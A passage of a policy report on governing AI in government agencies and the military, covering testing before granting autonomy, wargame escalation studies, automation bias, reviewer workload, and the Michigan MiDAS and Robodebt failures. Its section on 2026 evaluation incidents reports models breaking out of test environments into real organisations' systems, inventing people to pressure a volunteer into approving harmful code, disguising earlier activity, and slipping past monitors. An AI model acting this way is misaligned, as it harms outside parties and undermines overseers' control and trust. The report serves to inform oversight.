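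That clearance determines only where the data may go. With millions of users, the department can't classify each task in advance, so users must largely judge for themselves which tasks suit a chatbot. Many uses, such as filling out travel forms, are probably harmless, but others, such as writing reports to Congress, deserve more thought. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, so an invented figure in one could mislead the people responsible for catching the department's mistakes.

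GenAI.mil gives many people access to AI models but has not so far integrated them very deeply. Its version of ChatGPT centres on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions that staff set up for a repeated job. A chatbot that drafts text for 2 million people may well be less dangerous than one agent that can change a single payment database. But the models can become more deeply integrated without any new decision about who gets access. A custom GPT that one officer builds for convenience can become the way a whole unit does its work, and the Pentagon has announced that it will add more features to ChatGPT over time. If one of those features lets the model send messages or change records, everyone on the platform will be able to use it for that at once. The Pentagon should review each such feature as a new deployment and start with a small group of users.

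Having several suppliers makes it easier to leave one, because a user who loses access to one chatbot can open another. An official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock". But the custom GPTs may be harder to move. The more of its routine work a unit builds into one company's product, the less the other two suppliers will help if that company raises its prices or the Pentagon bans it.

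## What to test before giving a system more authority

Suppose a benefits agency's AI assistant has drafted letters for six months, and the agency's managers now want it to send them too. They need to know how often its letters are wrong and what it does when it can't finish a job properly. Tests that measure its error rate often reveal little about how it behaves when it can't finish.

### Five kinds of test

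The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that testers give to many models to compare them. Benchmarks help an agency draw up a shortlist, but a high average score can hide a weakness in the task the agency cares about. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Newer models may have overcome those faults, but an agency has to test for them.

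It can do so with a trial on its own cases, using old claims whose correct outcome it has confirmed. The number of claims limits what it can conclude. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

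If a system processes 300 past claims without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%. In an agency that handles 10,000 claims a month, that would mean about 100 serious errors a month. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims without a serious error. Both estimates hold only if the past claims resemble future ones.

In shadow running, the system processes live claims while staff decide them as before, without seeing its output. This tests it on current forms and rules. Suppose the system and the staff disagree on 150 of 2,000 claims. Either could be wrong, so reviewers should settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the system. They should also check some claims where the two agreed, in case both made the same mistake. Shadow running can't show how staff will behave once they see the system's recommendations.

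Red-teaming means paying people to try to make the system fail, for instance by giving it a claim that it can't complete within its permissions. A red team can prove that a failure is possible, but its results are a poor estimate of how often the failure will occur in ordinary work, because the testers are deliberately trying to cause failures.

Finally, in a staged release the agency gives the system real authority over a small share of the work and expands it if the results are good. This is the only test that includes the consequences for claimants, but the stage has to last long enough for them to appear. If people have 30 days to object to a decision, a two-week stage will miss many of the objections.

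| Test | Who can run it | What they should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Provider or independent tester | The exact model version, its tools and settings, and its poor scores as well as its good ones |
| Trial on own cases | Deployer | Types of error to the provider, and error rates for different groups of claimants to policymakers |
| Shadow running | Deployer, while users decide the same cases | To users, where the system went wrong and where they did |
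| Red-teaming | Provider for the model, deployer or a specialist for the whole system | Which safeguards the testers switched off, and any weakness that other customers may share |
| Staged release | Deployer, within policymakers' rules | Errors, complaints and reversals, to policymakers and the public |

Policymakers seldom run these tests themselves, but they can require the results, and some governments have their own testers. Inconclusive results should also inform the decision. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An agency with inconclusive results can likewise keep a system's permissions limited until it has a clearer answer.

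### Language models in simulated crises

A military command can't easily test a model on past nuclear crises, because there have been few and nobody knows what would have happened if leaders had chosen differently. Researchers have used simulated crises instead.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an early study, tested five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having each run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios. The researchers scored every action, from −2 points for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and sometimes in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through safety training.

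Kenneth Payne used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On Payne's escalation scale, the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins at 450, and a full strategic nuclear exchange is 1,000, the maximum. Every model made nuclear threats, but the models crossed 450 less often and rarely reached strategic war. Some of the strategic wars were accidental, because the game could randomly push a move further up the scale than the player intended. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice this way, after choosing 725 in one case and 950 in the other.

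When they were losing, the models never offered even a symbolic concession, and at most became less aggressive. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a deadline approached, so a tester who had left out the deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

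Such games may not predict the advice a model gives to real staff. In a game, the model plays the leader and its moves take effect, whereas a staff officer chooses what to ask and can ignore the answer. The researchers also write the list of possible moves, and a model that sees a nuclear strike on the list may treat the exercise as the sort of story in which someone uses it. Payne also ran only 21 games, with no human players. In the earlier *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

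The games are still useful for deciding what to test. If a model never concedes anything as a player, it may also leave out concessions when an officer asks for options. A command could check this in its own exercises by comparing how often the system and human planners include backing down in their lists of options. Commands should also test more than escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

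### Tests that reached the outside world

In 2026, several AI companies learned that their safety tests had caused harm. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations.

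Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise against fictional targets, in an environment built by an outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet, so Claude did not need to break out as OpenAI's models had. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Either company could have noticed the fault by checking the connection before each exercise, watching the runs live, or reading more of the records afterwards. Two of the three affected organisations had not spotted the intrusion either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months.

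Other companies used the same tester, Irregular, so an agency that sees test results from four providers may think it has four independent checks when all four relied on one contractor. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" after the company's Muse Spark model entered another firm's systems. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular said the cause was the same, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular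 has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, had a similar incident for a different reason. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download the tools they needed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer to approve harmful code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

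This began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Nobody was using a monitor designed for the test itself. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Any deployer can make the same mistake with a permission that was reasonable when granted.

### Why earlier tests missed the problem

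In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its alignment assessment found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

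The models' behaviour is partly excusable because their instructions were false and a hacking exercise involves attacking things. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, but an agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but when its researchers simulated ordinary software and data work that a model could finish only by crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs.

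Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. None included a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules. Tasks that cannot be completed within the rules are common in offices. A claim may need a medical record that the hospital has lost, or a form that the assistant has no permission to open. Agencies should therefore include such tasks in their tests and count a plain report of failure as the right answer.

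Clear instructions also help. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, engaged with the real company's system in 69% of replays of an incident it was involved in. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may turn out to be false (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Testers must also verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and have a monitor that can end a run. An agency that tests impossible tasks on purpose would need to be especially strict about isolation.

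The monitor needs its own test. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model's reasoning had not mentioned it. It is therefore safer to run a monitor both with and without the model's reasoning.

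Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulations. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic urges caution because its newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. METR is independently investigating Anthropic's incidents, and the European Commission reportedly plans its own investigation.

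### Replacing one model with another

An agency can pass every test and then lose the benefit by changing the model, even if the new model comes from the same company. These are some of the results from Anthropic's simulations:

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to cross a boundary in software and data work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
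| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A customer who replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Mythos 5 would have got a model three times as likely to do severe harm in one test and somewhat less likely to cross a boundary in the other. A single safety score would not have shown both differences. Anthropic cautions against relying on the exact order of the models, and the hacking rates are probably too high because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

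If an agency replaces an assistant's model but keeps its permissions, including the power to send letters, the new model might mark files as complete without reading the evidence, even if the old one rarely cut corners. Models would probably cut corners at different rates in the agency's work than in Anthropic's simulations, but the agency would have no reason to assume that the new model behaves like the old one.

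Even two versions of one model can differ. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 both with and without exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Customers would have had trouble discovering this choice on their own, so providers should tell deployers about such trade-offs.

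When the model changes, the system should therefore go back to only giving advice until the new model has passed the same tests. This takes time, and an agency may need to hurry if the new version fixes a security flaw. In that case it can install the update at once and restore the permissions once the new model passes.

### What to require at each step

The evidence should become more demanding as a system moves up the levels of autonomy. For the benefits agency, a reasonable set of requirements would be:

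| Step | Evidence to require | Result that should stop the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start advising staff | A trial on the agency's own cases, then shadow running | More serious errors than staff make, or errors concentrated in one group of claimants |
| Act when a person approves | Red-teaming of the whole system in a sealed copy, with the permissions it will have and some impossible tasks | An attempt to get around a control, even if the control holds |
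| Act alone when staff can undo the action | A staged release, with a live monitor and deliberate errors to test it | The monitor misses the deliberate errors, or staff can't undo real ones in time |
| Act alone when nobody can undo the action | Enough clean cases to show that the error rate is below a limit set by policymakers, and an independent check of the results | Too few cases to show it |

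At any step, the agency should also stop if the provider won't say which version it tested, or if nobody is assigned to monitor the system afterwards. Three of the ten military offices in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system.

An agent may try to get around a control because the test is flawed. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. In such cases, the agency should hold off on giving the system more authority until it has corrected the test and run it again. The correction may not solve the problem, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

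Officials should write down the pass mark before they see any results, and count every attempt. If the agency requires 100 claims without a serious error, and the assistant's true error rate is 1%, it has about a 37% chance of passing by luck. If managers can run the test three times with fresh claims and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 75%.

There will often be too little evidence to justify the last step. If policymakers accept one wrongful, irreversible action in 100,000, the agency needs about 300,000 cases without one, or two and a half years of claims, and it would have to start again if the provider replaced the model. A command that wants a system to select targets would find this harder, because it would need a similar number of cases in which investigators had established what was at the site, and the enemy would change its behaviour long before they finished.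 Until someone can produce that evidence, a person should keep making the decision.

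## What users and human reviewers can decide in practice

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision protects the public only if that person can realistically say no. A caseworker may be allowed to reject an AI system's recommendation but have no time to read the file. Even a reviewer who signs every decision can't exercise judgment without time, independent information, competence, the power to refuse, and confidence that refusing won't be penalized.

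### How an approval can be empty

In a benefits office, the gaps might look like this:

| What the reviewer needs | How it can go missing | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Managers raise the number of claims without adding staff | Minutes between opening a file and approving it |
| Independent information | The screen shows the system's summary, and the medical report sits in another database | How often reviewers open the original documents |
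| Competence | The reviewer has never decided a claim without the system | Results on old claims with known answers |
| Power to refuse | The system acts unless someone objects by a deadline, or only a supervisor can overrule it | What happened after past refusals |
| No penalty for refusing | Accepting takes one click, while refusing takes a written explanation and counts against a daily target | Whether staff who refuse more often get worse appraisals |

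Independent information is probably the easiest of the five to overlook. In the Pentagon's Maven system, software marks a possible target in a video feed with a yellow box. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can then select the target, look at the weapons available nearby and compare options in the same interface. Someone who checks a target there may be comparing the system's suggestion with the data that produced it. If a record is out of date, as in the Minab school strike, rereading it won't reveal the mistake. A useful check needs something independent, such as a new image or an analyst who works from different sources.

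Staff who only approve recommendations may also gradually lose the skill they need to spot a bad one. Feng and colleagues note that people keep learning when they do part of a task themselves, even if an AI agent could do all of it. A benefits office could therefore have each caseworker decide a few claims a week without AI help.

The penalty for rejecting an AI system's recommendation is often informal. Suppose a caseworker overrules a recommendation to stop a payment, and the claimant later turns out to have lied. Her name is on the decision, whereas she could have pointed to the software if she had accepted a recommendation that proved wrong. She can see that accepting is safer for her, even if nobody threatens her.

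### Experiments with aircraft and teachers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security decisions, which covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

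How often participants changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. This suggests that if an agency gave complete novices a short introduction to AI, they could become more trusting without becoming more careful. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compared different people rather than following anyone through a course. Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

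Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is a follow-up that looks directly at errors. It compares 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who took the same test, with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all the easier trials, including ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model puts the rates at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

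This result gives some support to Kahn and colleagues' view that military education helps, although they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later. The statistical model adjusts for the difference in skill, but it can't account for the pressures of combat, and the cadets had nothing at stake except a few bonus points in a course.

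The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and it concludes that distrust of the algorithm was much more common than excessive trust. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the 45% probably includes many people who kept an answer because the algorithm agreed with it. The count is described as covering only trials in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals are close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice.

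Rejecting an automated system's correct advice can be deadly, and so can relying on the system when it is wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, after dismissing what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification and a habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

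Reviewers may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, however, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human.

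A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, did not find this selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, nobody knows how long the effect lasts. An agency can watch for selective adherence by comparing how often its reviewers overrule the system for different groups of claimants. The overall rate could look acceptable even if reviewers accept nearly every bad recommendation about one group.

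### When the adviser can explain itself

In all these experiments the advice was a short verdict or prediction, but a language model can also give paragraphs of fluent reasons and answer objections. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that many such models are optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference. It also warns that standard tests of models show little about how people under pressure in a military hierarchy will respond to the models.

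In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73% on average, and the group with unaltered advice scored 85%. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

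So wrong advice from language models also leads competent people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. The size of the effect in a benefits office or a command post is unknown. The trial doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained comparison group, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in that trial, which helps claimants overall but may make each remaining mistake harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Someone who has checked 300 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

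### Can a reviewer make a bad system more acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that the policies may do harm. He argues that people can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. Algorithmic advice can improve people's accuracy, but they are usually bad at judging when to depart from it. Police officers assigned to oversee an algorithm have followed its incorrect advice even though they were free to reject it. American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, but this typically makes their decisions worse.

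The second step is political. Officials who could not defend letting software decide alone can win approval by promising that a person will review each decision. The public then gets a flawed system with a safeguard that doesn't work, and officials can blame the reviewer for the system's errors. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

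Some reviewers catch faults. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff at a child abuse hotline who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had what the caller had told them.

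Earlier research summarised in that paper points to conditions an agency can change. Time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it. Kahn and colleagues add that the most effective interfaces encourage users to check a recommendation independently, and that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. An agency can encourage independent checking by having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, so they may understate automation bias in offices where the recommendation appears first. But reviewers then have to do the whole job themselves, so the agency saves much less time.

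Green and the defenders of human review disagree less than they appear to. Better interfaces, training and lighter workloads may all help, but an agency that relies on these measures should still have to show that its reviewers catch errors. Green's criticism applies fully to an agency that has never measured whether they do.

### When the workload doubles

The calculation for 10,000 benefit claims assumed that reviewers always catch 70% of errors, but haste could make them less accurate. In an invented example, six reviewers check 1,200 recommendations during an eight-hour shift without breaks. They have 2,880 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes per recommendation. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 60 errors. At the 70% rate, the reviewers catch 42 and miss 18.

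The agency then doubles the volume to 2,400 recommendations and keeps the same six people. They have 1.2 minutes for each recommendation, and their catch rate falls to 40%. They catch 48 of the 120 errors and miss 72, four times as many as before.

The agency's own statistics could easily hide this. Reviewers correctly rejected 3.5% of recommendations before the change and 2% after it. A manager who sees the drop may conclude that the system has improved, although its error rate is the same.

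Spreading the reviewers across everything may not even be the best use of them:

| | 1,200 recommendations, all reviewed | 2,400, all reviewed in a hurry | 2,400, a random half reviewed properly | 2,400, the riskier half reviewed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Errors in total | 60 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Errors caught | 42 | 48 | 42 | 67 |
| Errors that pass | 18 | 72 | 78 | 53 |

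Rushing through all 2,400 cases catches only six more errors than reviewing half of them carefully and ignoring the rest. The last column shows the results if the agency can identify a riskier half that contains 80% of the errors. Careful review of that half catches many more errors than hurried review of everything. But the agency would have to admit that nobody checks the other half, which it can't do if it has promised a human decision in every case. It may prefer hurried review because that appears to keep the promise, even though it is worse for claimants.

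With twelve reviewers, each recommendation would again get 2.4 minutes, and the reviewers would miss 36 errors. An agency that can't afford twelve reviewers could limit the number of recommendations instead.

The fall from 70% to 40% is an assumption, but an agency can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. It could mix 40 recommendations with known errors into a month's work, and stop any that reviewers approve from taking effect. Reviewers would catch about 28 at the 70% rate and 16 at the 40% rate, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

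### Target options "within seconds"

The Pentagon's new Agent Network raises the same problem with much higher stakes. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders will make every decision. It also promises rigorous testing and oversight throughout development and use.

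Senior officers have described existing tools in similar terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, and added that AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. The distinction is sound in principle, but a system can go from supporting the kill chain to controlling it without any change in the rules if officers have less and less time to disagree with it.

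A command can use software to produce options faster without approving them faster. Suppose a staff needs three hours to gather intelligence on a target and one hour to check the result. If software cuts the three hours to seconds, the commander can choose to keep the hour of checking and still finish in a quarter of the time, or to cut the check to ten minutes and get through six times as many targets with the same reviewers. A unit under missile attack can't spend an hour checking, but staff planning a campaign of air strikes often can.

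CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support software could speed up the supply of ammunition and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties, with fewer staff and without losing quality or human judgment. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has already used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were not there to review targets, but a process with a hundredth of the staff still has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

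The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the aim for AI in command as "human decisions at machine speed". A person cannot literally decide at machine speed when the decision requires them to look at new evidence. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI's part in the strikes on Iran have obscured the more serious question of how quickly armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of those targets before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. It would be more worrying for targets that appeared after the fighting began.

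At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was a serving defence official, so members did not hear the Pentagon explain how much time its reviewers have.

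Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about how much force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians, as well as the choice of target. Each of these decisions takes time to check, and an officer who has confirmed that a building is a military site may have only seconds left to check whether civilians live nearby.

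Commanders' decisions can matter more than the reviewer's. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested suspected fighters as targets in Gaza, said staff had only seconds to review each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If a commander lowers that level, the list grows and includes more wrong names, so an analyst who works as carefully as before will approve more of them.

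A command that wants its reviewers to have a real choice should set a minimum review time for targets that pose no immediate threat, or a maximum number per reviewer per shift, and let only a named senior officer relax the limit. Reviewers can't protect their review time themselves, because the officer who wants more targets is usually the one who writes their appraisals.

### Users who widen access themselves

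Users usually have too little power to refuse AI, but they can have more power to expand its use than anyone intended. A caseworker with a long medical report might paste it into a chatbot on her own phone and ask for a summary. This gives an outside company a claimant's medical history, and the agency's contract, access limits and records don't cover what happens next. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and the claimant appeals, the agency won't know AI played a part.

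It is hard to tell how common this is, because staff have good reason to hide it. They usually do it to get through their work, so a ban alone may only make them more discreet. An agency will probably achieve more by providing an approved tool for the same task and letting staff report past use without punishment. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil may have reduced the temptation, since people with an approved chatbot at work have less need for a private one.

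But approved platforms can let users do more than a chatbot would. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a defence intelligence security official who is enthusiastic about letting people "build their own agents". The official also said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. This is the view of one unnamed official who does not work on Agent Network, but the difficulty is easy to believe. If 10,000 people each build two agents, the department has 20,000 small deployments, and nobody has defined the task or restricted the permissions for most of them.

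Cody Nichols, who has run dozens of AI agents at home as a hobby since 2023, thinks the armed forces should treat agents as subordinates. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the commander must own every authority and risk, since agents can't answer for what they do. That is a good rule for agents the commander knows about, but a commander can't own the risk of an agent that a sergeant built and connected to the unit's files without the commander's knowledge.

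A register of agents would help if each entry took only minutes to complete. Staff could freely build agents that only read material the builder is already allowed to see and produce drafts for the builder. An agent that sends messages, changes records or runs when its builder is away would need an owner, an expiry date and someone else's approval before the platform granted those permissions.

Routine approval can widen an AI system's access. Suppose an assistant asks a caseworker for permission 40 times a day, and one request in 500 would do harm. On average, she will click "allow" for more than two working weeks before she meets a harmful request, and by then she will have learned to treat the requests as a formality. If "allow" also means "don't ask again", a single click can make the access permanent.

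The agency can remove most of these requests by permitting harmless actions in advance and blocking dangerous ones outright. If two or three a day remain, the caseworker can read them. Each request should state what the assistant will be able to do and for how long, and the access should end when the claim ends.

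## Assigning responsibility and withdrawing authority after a failure

When an automated system harms people, an investigator can ask who decided how deeply to integrate it, who knew of the problem, who could have stopped it, and who bore the consequences. Four failures are documented well enough to attempt answers. Two involved benefit systems and two involved missiles, and only the most recent took place in a campaign that used current AI.

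### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a computer system supplied mainly by the contractor FAST Enterprises, to accuse people of fraud without a caseworker's involvement. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match, often through an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. Claimants who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud and a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, which the agency could take from their wages and tax refunds.

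The agency later reviewed the findings it had made up to August 2015. IEEE Spectrum published the results in 2018:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The first group had about 34,000 false accusations and the second had about 10,000. The error rate in the second group was about half that in the first, but human involvement may not have caused the difference, since the cases that reached a person may have been different to begin with. The second group's 44% error rate is also terrible for a process that involved people.

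The fault would have been easy to find. If 85% of findings are wrong, a random sample of ten files will contain at least six wrong ones 99% of the time, and one person could have read ten files in a day or two. Instead the agency kept issuing automated findings for almost two years, roughly 1,500 of them false each month. Lawyers for claimants sued in April 2015, and the fully automated findings stopped that August.

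The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the Michigan constitution, and the state settled for $20 million. Claimants had less success against the people and companies involved. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the remaining defendants, including FAST, in a separate case over MiDAS. Taxpayers therefore paid the compensation, and many victims received it years after losing wages, homes or credit.

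### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale, and senior officials were warned before it began. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the government presumed a debt and left the person to disprove it. The method fails for anyone whose income varies. A student who earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on benefits with no income, appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

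Ministers and senior officials who wanted savings chose this policy. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The 2015 cabinet proposal said that no new legislation was necessary. In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services at the time of the proposal, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding.

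Officials had further chances to stop the scheme, which Holmes called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". From March 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal could have produced a binding judgment, but the government did not appeal, and it did not apply the rulings to other people. It relied on averages alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

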